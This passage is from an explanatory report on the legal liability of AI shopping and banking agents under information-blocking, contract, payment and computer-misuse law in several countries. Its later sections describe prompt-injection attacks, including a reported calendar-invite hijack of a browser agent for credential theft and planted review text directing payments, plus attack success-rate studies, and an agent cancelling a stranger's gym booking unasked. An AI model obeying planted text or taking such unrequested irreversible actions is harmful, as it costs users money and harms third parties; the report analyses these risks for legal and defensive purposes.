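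PointClickCare began showing some of these users CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from bots, that were too distorted for people to solve. Users who failed lost access. Real Time sued, and a federal trial judge in Maryland ordered PointClickCare to stop using unreadable puzzles against Real Time. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and four other states, upheld the order.

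The Cures Act doesn't let private companies sue, so Real Time relied on Maryland's unfair competition law. The Fourth Circuit agreed that conduct that probably amounted to information blocking could support that claim. PointClickCare invoked several exceptions, including those for security and system performance, but the court found that it probably hadn't met their conditions. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, like the Ninth Circuit's in Amazon v. Perplexity.

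The parties correspond closely to those in an agent dispute. The nursing home is the user, Real Time is the provider and PointClickCare is the platform. Real Time's software logs in from outside with the user's credentials, as a cloud agent does. Under Power Ventures, Real Time would have needed permission it didn't have once the platform clearly objected. In the Fourth Circuit, the objection was probably unlawful, so PointClickCare's technical barrier, like the one Amazon put up against Comet, became evidence against PointClickCare.

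This result doesn't extend to shopping agents, because no statute forbids a shop from withholding a customer's order history. It might eventually extend to banking agents. If a revised CFPB rule takes effect, a provider that a bank has wrongly denied access could argue that the refusal is unfair competition under state law, even if section 1033 gives the provider no right to sue. The provider would first have to qualify as a representative under the new rule.

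### The proposal on autonomous AI

In December 2025 the health department proposed changing the definitions of "access" and "use" in the information-blocking rules to make clear that they include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. A record company could then no longer argue that the law protects only people who read records themselves. The department also proposed deleting a provision that lets companies refuse third parties who want to change records. That would matter for agents that update a patient's list of medicines rather than only read it.

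The comment period closed in late February 2026. The wording has no legal force until the department adopts it in a final rule, but the Fourth Circuit's decision already protects some automated access.

Under the proposal, an agent could act only for someone entitled to the records, such as the patient or a clinic, and privacy law would still limit what a clinic's agent may see. A record company could keep out an agent with a specific security flaw, but only if the company treated other software with the same flaw the same way. Prompt injection will test that condition, because text hidden in a medical record could mislead almost any agent that reads it, including the record company's own.

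## Purchases and payments made by an agent: when the user is bound

If a user asks an agent for one $40 kettle and the agent orders ten, contract law determines whether the user owes the shop $400, while payment law determines who bears the loss if the money has already left the user's account. The two can lead to different results. For example, a thief's purchase doesn't oblige the user to pay the shop, but a user who reports the theft late may still lose some of the money.

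### Does the user owe the shop for ten kettles?

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that applies to contracts made by software. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly upholds contracts made by an electronic agent if the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound.

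The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to begin or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters treated an electronic agent as the tool of the person using it, so its order counts as that person's act. One of their examples is a computer that orders goods when it receives certain inventory information. An AI agent has more discretion than that, but when it places an order, its user has still made a contract with the shop, even without seeing the checkout page.

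The drafters wanted courts to attribute an order to "the person operating or programing the machine", not to the machine. The user operates an AI agent, but the provider programs it. A shop will normally hold the user responsible, because the user holds the account and receives the goods. The Ninth Circuit's description of Comet's Assistant as the user's tool supports the shop's position.

The drafters also foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to adapt the definition. The user chose to rely on the agent and had a better chance than the shop of predicting what it would buy. This weakens the argument a user could make that nobody should owe money for a purchase they could not have predicted.

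The Act has three rules for changes and errors in an order:

1. If the user and the shop agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel an order if the procedure would have caught the error.
2. If an individual makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software, which gave no chance to correct it, the individual can cancel. They must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.
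3. In all other cases, the general law of mistake and the parties' contract decide.

The rule on individuals' mistakes doesn't help here, because the user gave a correct instruction and the agent misread it. It probably wouldn't help a user who typed "10" by accident either, because that user made the mistake with their own software and the shop's checkout page gave the agent a chance to correct the quantity.

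In the drafters' closest example, a buyer orders 100 widgets through a computer system that changes the number to 1,000. The buyer could cancel if the seller skipped an agreed check. For example, a shop that had agreed to confirm large orders by text message, but forgot, might lose the sale. The buyer loses this protection if the agent can read the text and reply "yes".

Most disputes will therefore depend on the law of mistake. If only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer can generally cancel only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. Even then, a court may decide that the buyer took the risk. A shop has little reason to question a $400 order for ten kettles, which a small office might place. It would have more reason to question a household's $20,000 order for 500. The user probably owes the $400, and the best remedy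 is the shop's return policy. If the shop accepts nine unopened kettles, the user gets back $360, less any postage.

The agent might also tick a box for a free trial that turns into a $12 monthly membership. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires a seller to get the consumer's "express informed consent" before charging for such a plan. A seller that knows software ticked the box will struggle to show it had this consent. Consumers can't sue under the Act, so they depend on the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to enforce it.

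### Unauthorized transfers and the "furnished" exception

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers money that leaves a consumer's bank account by debit card, electronic transfer or payment app, and limits the consumer's loss if the transfer was unauthorized. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" from which the consumer receives no benefit.

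The definition excludes transfers by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An access device is a card, code or other means that the consumer can use to move money, so a banking password is one. The official commentary applies this exclusion to family members and coworkers who go beyond their instructions. Someone who lends a cousin a debit card to withdraw $20 bears the whole loss if the cousin withdraws $300.

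The consumer has to notify the bank to end this exposure. Deleting the agent or withdrawing its permission in the provider's settings does not notify the bank.

The exception applies only to a person, which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization, so it can cover an AI agent's provider but not the software itself. The user's position then depends on who initiated the transfer. If the user initiated it with the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet suggests, the transfer was not unauthorized because nobody else initiated it. If the provider initiated it from a cloud browser with the user's password, the exception applies because the user furnished the password to the provider. Either way, a mistake by the agent does not make the transfer unauthorized.

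Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" because, in its view, a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is generally responsible for the resulting transactions. Others are less certain. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI could "dramatically increase bank liability". The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) leaves open whether authorizing an agent amounts to providing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent.

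Goodwin is probably right about ordinary mistakes, though the result could differ if the provider runs its own payment wallet. Regulation E treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with consumers to provide transfer services. Such a provider would have to investigate errors its customers report, including incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. It would also struggle to argue that customers had furnished it with an access device that it had issued to them.

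Regulators had not applied the authority test in Regulation E to AI agents as of November 2026, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of Congress that consumer protection law "plainly applies regardless of whether a company uses AI", and urged them to monitor how the law applies to agents. The quoted statement is a good response to a bank that blames its own software, but it doesn't settle what happens when the consumer uses the AI.

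A year earlier, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) had asked for clarification that the rules on correcting errors apply when consumers themselves get the amount or recipient wrong. That clarification would help the buyer of ten kettles more than a ruling on the word "furnished" would.

Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". This is a fair objection to making users pay for every choice an agent makes, but it has little weight under current law, because the commentary holds consumers liable even when a person they authorized exceeded that authority.

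### How much the user can lose

If a transfer is unauthorized, the limit on the user's loss depends mainly on how quickly they report it. The amounts below come from the CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* and, for credit cards, from its Regulation Z commentary, *Comment for 1026.12*.

| When the user tells the bank | Most the user can lose from a bank account | Most the user can lose on a credit card |
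|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen the access device | $50 | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the transfer | $500 | $50 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented | $50 |

A consumer loses nothing if someone without authority uses only the credit card's number and printed details to order online.

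A user's carelessness doesn't raise these liability limits. A consumer who writes a PIN on the card has the same protection as one who memorizes it, so a bank can't make a user pay more for ignoring warnings about prompt injection. A contract can't take the protection away either. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* quotes a ban on waivers that covers any agreement between a consumer and "any other person", which would include an AI provider's terms. Google's clause making users responsible for Gemini's actions therefore doesn't reduce their rights against their bank.

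### Three payments that go wrong

If the user's debit card paid for the ten kettles, Regulation E's limits on liability for unauthorized transfers do not apply, because the user authorized the agent to buy and received the goods. Unless the shop accepts a return, the user has spent $360 more than intended.

A user who paid by credit card has a better chance of getting the money back. Regulation Z has a similar rule about people who exceed their authority, but Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a copy of Goodwin's note, points out that consumers can dispute charges for goods they did not accept. A user who refuses the parcel, or promptly sends back nine kettles, can plausibly dispute the $360. The shop will answer that it sent what the agent ordered. If the user wins, the shop will usually bear the cost.

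Hidden text in a product review could make an agent send $900 from the user's bank account to a stranger, a payment the user did not want and got nothing for. The CFPB's FAQs treat a transfer as unauthorized if a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet. A hijacked local agent is a close parallel, because the attacker also uses the consumer's own device to make a payment.

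The bank could respond that Regulation E generally doesn't protect consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money themselves, and that tricking the user's tool is no different. But a scam victim decides to pay the scammer, and this user never decided to make the payment. With a cloud agent, the bank could add that the provider made the payment with a password the user furnished. That argument is stronger, although the commentary seems to be about a trusted person who chooses to overspend, and here an outsider controlled the payment. The user should win with either kind of agent, more clearly with a local one. A user who wins and reports promptly loses at most $50, while one who loses bears the full $900.

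A credit card would again help the user. Regulation Z's commentary covers a person who obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, which includes an attacker who never had the card details. Regulation E's equivalent comment mentions only someone who obtained the access device itself.

The law is clearest when a thief takes credentials from the provider. The FAQs describe a consumer who shares account details with a company, and a hacker who then steals them from the company. The hacker's transfer is unauthorized because the consumer furnished the details to the company, not the hacker.

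Suppose the provider emails the user about such a theft on Monday. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $200 on Thursday, and the user calls the bank on Friday. The two business days ended on Wednesday, so the user is liable for $50 of Tuesday's transfer. If the bank shows that a timely call would have prevented Thursday's transfer, the user is also liable for that $200, for a total of $250, and the bank bears the other $250. A call on Wednesday would have limited the user's loss to $50.

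Proof may be difficult in the prompt injection case. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. With a local agent, the bank's records will show an ordinary session on the customer's usual laptop, but the bank still has the burden of proving that the transfer was authorized. According to the FAQs, the CFPB faulted one institution for rejecting disputes merely because the customers had paid the same merchant before. Rejecting a claim merely because the payment came from the customer's laptop would be a similar failure.

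### The same payments in Europe

PSD2, the EU directive that lets licensed services into bank accounts, has no equivalent of the "furnished" exception. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Most online payments also require strong customer authentication, which takes at least two kinds of proof from among something the customer knows (such as a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). The customer's approval of an online payment must be for a specific amount and recipient.

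If a payment is unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer's share of the loss depends on what happened:

- The payer can lose up to €50 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated means of payment, but nothing if they could not have detected this before the payment.
- The payer loses everything after acting fraudulently, or after breaching their duties deliberately or through gross negligence. Those duties include taking reasonable steps to keep credentials safe.
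- The payer loses nothing if the bank did not require strong authentication, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

If the kettles cost €40 each, the bank would ordinarily ask the user to approve a €400 payment on their phone, where they could notice the mistake. If they approved it without reading, the payment would be authorized.

A user who gave the agent standing permission to buy may have another remedy. PSD2 gives payers eight weeks to request a refund of some payments that go through the seller, such as card payments, if the authorization did not specify the amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. European consumer law offers a simpler solution, because it lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The user can return the goods for a refund, though they may have to pay the postage. American shoppers usually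 depend on the shop's return policy.

An instruction to pay €900 hidden in a product review often fails at the authentication step, because the user's phone shows an unfamiliar recipient. If the user approves the payment anyway, the bank will say it was authorized and refuse a refund. The European Commission's 2023 proposal would make banks refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank, but that would not normally cover a planted review. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of fraud by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. It isn't clear whether this covers a payment in which the fraudster deceived only the software.

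The European user faces the greatest risk of loss if the agent can complete authentication itself, for example because it has the PIN and can read text messages. The user did not consent to the €900 payment, but the bank can argue that giving the agent both factors was gross negligence. If the bank proves this, the user bears the whole loss. The bank's argument is much weaker if the provider has a license to initiate payments, because customers have a legal right to use licensed services.

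In the theft case, a stolen password alone should not be enough to make the payments. If the bank let the payments through without strong authentication, the user loses nothing. If the thief passed strong authentication, the user could lose up to €50, because the provider's email came before the first payment. The bank could claim the full €500 by proving that the user was grossly negligent in sharing the credentials or in waiting until Friday to call.

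American law mainly penalizes late reporting, while European law also penalizes serious carelessness. A European user is better protected when the agent must ask before each payment, but can end up worse off than an American if they have given the agent everything it needs to pay without asking.

### How agent-payment schemes record what the user approved

Technology companies and card networks have started building records of what users tell their agents to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user approved. For a user who wants a kettle for up to $50, the process works roughly like this:

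1. The user signs an Intent Mandate that states the request and its limits.
2. The agent finds a kettle, and the shop signs the checkout it is offering.
3. If the user is present, they approve that specific purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If they are away, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the limits.
4. A Payment Mandate can tell the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

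*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the first and third steps, and *Quantifying Trust* (2026) explains the difference between present and absent users. The protocol has since changed, and *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) refers to signed Checkout and Payment Mandates.

A signed-mandate system should reject an order for ten kettles at $400 if the user set a limit of $50. The system helps less if the agent misreads the request before the user signs. A user who hurriedly signs a mandate for "ten kettles, up to $400" gives the shop strong evidence against them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that these records do not show whether the signed cart matched the person's request, and that they exist only where a merchant has adopted the system.

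Prompt injection causes the same difficulty. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, says that mandates counter attacks that alter an agent's instructions as it passes them on. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites tests by Debi and colleagues in which planted text manipulated the agent before anything was signed. A signature reveals later changes to an order, but not whether the agent wrote the order under an attacker's influence. The limits still help, because an attacker who tricks the agent into buying from a fake shop gets no more than $50.

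AP2 is much more useful for recording approval than for determining who pays. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, its specification explains how to combine mandates and receipts in a dispute, but *Quantifying Trust* notes that the protocol sets no rules for reimbursement or dispute resolution. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardizes checkout steps, such as creating, updating and completing an order, and uses the merchant's existing payment system.

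The card networks have mostly fitted agents into their existing rules. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Mastercard's Agent Pay lets merchants accept agents' payments under their current card agreements. American Express has gone further with Agent Purchase Protection, under which it commits to back purchases that registered agents make for its cardholders. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force on agents. Worldpay tells merchants that "no liability shift exists yet".

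Card networks promise that cardholders will not pay for unauthorized transactions, which is more than federal law requires. But this promise does little for the buyer of ten kettles, because the agent had permission to buy. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that, to cut costs, agents may send payments through newer systems, such as those using stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), which may offer weaker protection.

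Mandates could eventually affect the "furnished" exception, which ends when the consumer tells the bank that a person's transfers are no longer authorized. If a bank receives a mandate with a $50 limit and still pays $400, the user can argue that the mandate was advance notice that the larger payment was not authorized. The bank would reply that "no longer authorized" refers to permission the consumer has withdrawn, not to a limit set at the start. The bank's reading is more natural, but it is less persuasive when the bank had the limit in its own records and could have refused the payment.

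## Computer-misuse law outside the United States

As of August 2026, no country had specific rules on when a platform may block an AI agent, according to 杨 (2026), *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Courts outside the United States therefore have to apply older statutes, as American courts do, but those statutes differ on who counts as entering a computer and whose permission matters. Suppose the user who wants a kettle lives in London, Berlin, Tokyo or Guangzhou, and the shop has told the provider to keep its agent out.

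### The United Kingdom: causing a computer to do something

The British statute is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits an offense, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, if three things are true:

1. They cause a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data in any computer, or to enable someone to secure it.
2. The access is unauthorised.
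3. They know that it is unauthorised when they cause the computer to act.

Perplexity won its appeal in California by arguing that its servers never contacted Amazon's. That argument would be much weaker in Britain, where the offense doesn't require contact between the defendant's computer and the victim's. When Perplexity's server works out the next click and sends it to the user's laptop, Perplexity causes two computers to perform functions in order to open pages in the user's account. Even if the user secures the access, the provider has arguably enabled it. A British case would therefore probably depend on whether the access was authorized, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided.

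The Act gives victims no right to sue. A shop would have to persuade the authorities to prosecute, bring a private prosecution, or sue under other law, such as contract law.

### Who is "entitled to control access"

Under section 17(5) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access is unauthorised if they are not "entitled to control access of the kind in question" and lack consent from "any person who is so entitled". One entitled person's consent is enough, so an account holder who is entitled can authorise access even if the online shop objects. If only the shop is entitled, the account holder's consent is not enough.

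The leading case is *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Allison* (1999). An American Express employee could open any customer's account on the company's system but had permission to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed the details to accomplices, who forged cards. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that her access was unauthorised. It read "control" as the power to authorise and forbid access, so her technical ability to open the accounts did not matter. That ability matters much more under *Van Buren*'s test of whether the gates are up or down.

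No reported British decision appears to settle whether an account holder can authorize an AI agent to access the account. At an online shop, for example, the user chooses the password and decides who sees the order history, and the words "any person" in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 allow for more than one controller. However, the user's power comes from the shop, which can close the account at any time. A court would more likely hold that the shop controls access to its servers, and then ask whether the shop had agreed to let customers use agents.

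Consent need not be explicit. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court accepted that anyone who runs an email server consents to ordinary messages, but not to a flood meant to disrupt it. By the same reasoning, a shop might have consented to an agent that browses like a customer, unless its terms forbid agents.

This makes British law potentially harsher on users than American law, because section 17 does not rule out treating a breach of terms as unauthorized access. The user's best defense rests on the phrase "of the kind in question". The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* lists ways of securing access, such as altering, copying, using or displaying data. If these are the kinds that section 17 means, displaying an order page is the same kind of access whether the user or the agent clicks, and the shop has already consented to it. That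 defense suits a local agent. The provider of a cloud agent needs consent to its own access, and after a letter from the shop it would struggle to deny knowing that the shop has refused.

A provider may also be liable under section 3A for supplying a tool that it believes people are likely to use to commit an offense under section 1. Section 3A would also apply to providers of local agents, but only if their users were committing offenses.

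### The British review

The UK government has been reviewing the Computer Misuse Act since 2021, mainly because security researchers say it criminalizes their work. In a parliamentary committee debate in February 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said he had "heard the criticisms" (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*). In May, the King's Speech included reform of the Act in a wider National Security Bill (Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

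The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects the bill to create a Cyber Crime Risk Order, which would restrict what cybercriminals can do, and to give security professionals more freedom. Police chiefs were still arguing for the orders in July (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). None of these measures would redefine unauthorised access, so the reform is unlikely to help people who use agents.

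For now, users of AI agents depend on prosecutors' judgment, as researchers do. The Record describes a researcher who told a senior officer about entering a criminal's network and was told that prosecutors would consider the public interest. Nobody is likely to face trial over an ordinary purchase made by an agent, but an informal assurance is a poor basis for a product with millions of users.

### The European Union: a security measure must give way

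The European Union sets a narrower minimum. *Directive 2013/40* (European Parliament and Council, 2013) requires member states to criminalize certain attacks on information systems. According to the European Parliament's *Judicial cooperation in criminal matters*, the directive's offense of illegal access covers access that is intentional, without right, not minor, and gained "by infringing a security measure".

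Article 2 defines conduct as "without right" if it is not authorized by the owner "or by another right holder of the system or of part of it", or not permitted under national law. Account holders could argue that they hold rights in their part of the shop's system. A licensed payment service has a stronger argument, because payment law permits it to access a customer's bank account.

Under Recital 17 in the directive's preamble, breaching a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only basis for the prosecution. Member states therefore need not punish the mere breach of a clause banning agents, although they may go further than the directive. The Netherlands, for example, does not require that a security measure be broken. Its criminal code also covers entry with a false key or under a false identity, which gives a prosecutor another argument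 when an agent poses as an ordinary browser.

### Germany's section 202a

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes a person who, without authority, obtains access to data that

- are not intended for that person, and
- have special protection against unauthorized access,

by overcoming that protection. The maximum sentence is three years.

A local agent in the user's session does not fit this description well, because the shop intends the order history for the user, and the user overcomes nothing by logging in with their own password. A cloud provider is more exposed because the shop may argue that it never intended the data for another company. But the provider used a working password supplied by its holder, so it is hard to say that it overcame the login. Getting past a technical barrier like Amazon's would be a better basis for a prosecution, provided the barrier protects data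 and does not only distinguish between browsers.

German courts do not require the protection to be strong. An IT contractor working for a customer of the software company Modern Solution found a readable password in the company's program and used it to open a database that also held other customers' data. A court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in 2024, and his appeals failed. The customer who hired him could not authorize that access. An agent that stays within its user's account poses much less legal risk, but one that finds a password and tries it elsewhere could expose its provider to similar liability if a court found that a person had the necessary intent.

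Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has been fairly tolerant of automated access. In 2011 it ruled for the seller of a program that ran on car buyers' own computers and searched several online marketplaces at once. A marketplace had claimed that the program infringed its database right, an EU right that protects investment in collecting data. The court found that each user took too little data to infringe, and it did not add the users' searches together.

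In 2014 the same court held that an online travel agent did not compete unfairly merely by collecting Ryanair's fares against the airline's terms. It suggested that overcoming a technical protection could be unfair competition, but a box ticked to accept the terms did not count as such a protection. Both rulings are civil and don't interpret section 202a, but they distinguish rules from technical barriers much as that section does. The 2011 decision is the closest German parallel to Comet, because the software ran on the user's machine and the court judged it by what the user did.

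### Ryanair v. PR Aviation: contracts still count

European platforms can still enforce their terms as contracts, sometimes more freely when no other law protects their data. PR Aviation ran a Dutch price-comparison site that automatically collected fares from Ryanair's website. To access the fares, it had ticked a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes.

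EU database law guarantees lawful users certain rights that a contract cannot remove. PR Aviation argued that these rights overrode Ryanair's terms. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed:

1. The guarantees belong to a directive that protects databases through copyright and the database right.
2. On the assumption that neither protects Ryanair's fares, that directive does not apply to them.
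3. The guarantees therefore don't apply either, and Ryanair can limit use by contract, subject to national law.

The result is odd, because a company with no right in its data can impose stricter terms than one that has such a right. In the kettle example, EU database law does not prevent the shop from banning agents in its terms if its catalog is unprotected. The ban could still fail under consumer law, which makes standard terms unenforceable if they create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. PR Aviation was a business that had accepted the terms itself, so the judgment gives a shop little help against an agent provider if only the provider's customers accepted them.

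### Japan: either permission is enough

Japan comes closest to the user-permission rule that Judge Reinhardt proposed in his dissent in Nosal. Its 1999 Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access forbids logging in over a network with another person's identification code, such as a password. The statute exempts anyone who has the consent of the system's administrator *or* of the person entitled to use the code. A cloud agent that logs in with the user's password, at the user's request, has the user's consent. A letter from the shop objecting to the agent would not end the exemption, but closing the account would, since the user would no longer be entitled to use the code.

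The Act is stricter about people who get around a login, for instance by exploiting a flaw, because only the administrator can consent to that. But it defines an access control as a function that checks an identification code before allowing access. Under that definition, evading a barrier that detects and blocks Comet is probably not an offense, because the barrier checks no such code, though a shop can still enforce its terms. McSherry and colleagues urged a similar position on the Ninth Circuit. No Japanese court appears to have applied the Act to an AI agent.

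### China: the first order against an agent

China is stricter, and one of its courts has already ruled on an agent. Its criminal law punishes people who break into computer systems or unlawfully take data from them if the circumstances are serious. In a case that prosecutors published as national guidance in 2017, an employee gave the login for the employer's system to an outsider, who downloaded data to sell. The court treated using the login beyond its authorized scope as an intrusion, much as the Ninth Circuit did in Nosal.

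Most disputes between platforms, however, fall under unfair competition law. *亚马逊赢得法院禁令* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains the "triple authorization" rule that Chinese courts developed for user data. The user must let the platform collect the data, the platform must let a third party have it, and the user must agree again to the third party's use. More recently, courts have allowed users some freedom to move their own data where this doesn't harm the platform.

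On April 30, 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court applied unfair competition law to an open-source agent. According to 钛媒体's *智能体第一案，判了什么*, a column on the technology site TMTPost, the software used the phone's accessibility service, a feature for disabled people, to tap, swipe and type for the user in other apps. The court ordered the developer to stop offering downloads, stop evading the platform's technical measures, and delete its tutorials and data. It did not accept the defense that the software was open source and non-profit. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) describes the order as an interim injunction, so the court has not made a final decision.

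The agent operated apps on the user's own device, as Comet operates a browser, yet the result was the opposite of the Ninth Circuit's. Liability under Chinese unfair competition law depends on whether one business wrongfully interfered with another's service, not on who entered a computer. A provider can interfere in this way through its customers' phones, so Amazon would have had a far easier case in Guangzhou.

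In a second Chinese case, the seller of a device that tapped the screen for delivery couriers, so that they could claim orders faster than their colleagues, had to pay the platforms 3 million yuan even though the couriers used their own accounts. It is one of the model cases that China's top court published in September, according to *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经). The device took work from other couriers, whereas an agent that buys a kettle takes nothing from other shoppers, so the ruling is a better precedent against agents that compete for scarce tickets than against agents that make ordinary purchases.

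Some Chinese lawyers dispute that a platform's consent is always required. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports on a seminar at Fudan University where several speakers treated the agent as the user's tool and saw no need for a second permission in everyday errands, though they accepted extra checks for payments. One lawyer, Chi Cheng, rejected both the view that every evasion is unlawful and the view that whatever the user wants is legitimate. He would weigh the benefit to users, the availability of gentler technical methods and the effect on competition. Speakers also warned against turning commercial disputes into prosecutions and would reserve criminal law for serious cases such as large-scale theft of protected data.

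Chi's test is more sensible than giving the platform an automatic veto, but it makes the outcome hard to predict. Some companies prefer to negotiate. TMTPost reports that the makers of the Doubao phone, whose assistant first operated other companies' apps without those companies' agreement, are now seeking permission from one platform after another.

### The kettle purchase in five countries

The table covers cases where the user has consented but the shop's terms forbid agents. The middle column concerns liability under computer-misuse law, except for China, where the agent case arose under unfair competition law.

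| Country | Whose consent does the provider need? | Is breach of terms alone enough? | Has a court ruled on an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (western states) | None for a local agent like Comet, which the user operates; probably the shop's too if the provider itself enters after a warning | No | Yes, at a preliminary stage in August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Anyone "entitled to control access", probably the shop | Unsettled | Apparently not |
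| Germany | Unsettled for a cloud agent, but someone must also overcome a protection | No | Apparently not, though courts have ruled on other automated tools |
| Japan | The user's or the shop's, if the agent logs in with the user's password | No | Apparently not |
| China | Probably both, if the agent evades technical measures | Unsettled; the Guangzhou order also involved evading technical measures | Yes, an interim order in April 2026 |

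## Who is responsible when an authorized agent causes an account compromise

An agent that a user has authorized to access an account can still cause an account compromise, in which someone who is not entitled to the account gains control of it, its data or its money. Computer-misuse law mostly concerns whether the agent was allowed to enter the account, so liability for what happens afterward usually depends on other law. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law.

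### How agents cause compromises

An attacker can take control of the agent with planted text. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs hijacked Comet through calendar invitations. The researchers could take files from the user's computer and credentials from the password manager 1Password without the user doing anything. Patches followed, but default settings left some weaknesses in place.

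Attackers can also target the agent's provider instead of the agent. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens that Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, held for its business customers. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of those customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. A provider that keeps sessions or passwords for many people is a similarly attractive target because one breach can expose many accounts.

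An agent can cause harm without an attacker being involved. In August 2026, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his agent to book a gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place while testing what it could do. He told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

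The user may also have given the agent too much permission. Andrew's agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act through a person's accounts and apps. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes a warning that it is dangerous to combine access to private data, the ability to communicate with outsiders, and exposure to unchecked content. OpenClaw had all three. Too much permission seldom causes a loss on its own, but it determines how much the user loses when something else goes wrong.

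### How often planted text works

Researchers have measured prompt injection far more than the other causes. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Perplexity, draws on pages that a browser agent in public use read between September 2025 and September 2026. After filters flagged suspicious pages, three AI models judged that 58,036 of them contained an instruction meant to divert an agent. That number doesn't show how common such pages are on the web, but it does show that attackers already use them.

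The researchers then gave agents built on seven AI models 1,024 ordinary tasks in a closed test environment, each on a page with planted text, and checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Text found on live pages, used unchanged, succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When software rewrote the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

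Many of those successful attacks only changed the agent's answer. Attacks that make the agent change something, such as a file or a message, matter more for an account. Rewritten versions of these attacks worked in 7.90% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 28.52% against GPT-5.5, and at least 59% against each of the other five models.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a much lower success rate for handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step web tasks. None of 140 attempts succeeded, which is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 2.6%. Saban attributes the 42% to 98% rates in other papers largely to retired models and computer-optimized attack text. The difference in success rates between the original and rewritten text in Chen and colleagues' study supports the point about optimization, but their rewritten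 text also worked on recent models.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports how the company's own browser agent performed against attacks that professional testers devised. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's earlier figures for an agent that operates a graphical interface.

| Test | Model | Conditions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Text as found on live pages | 0.49% |
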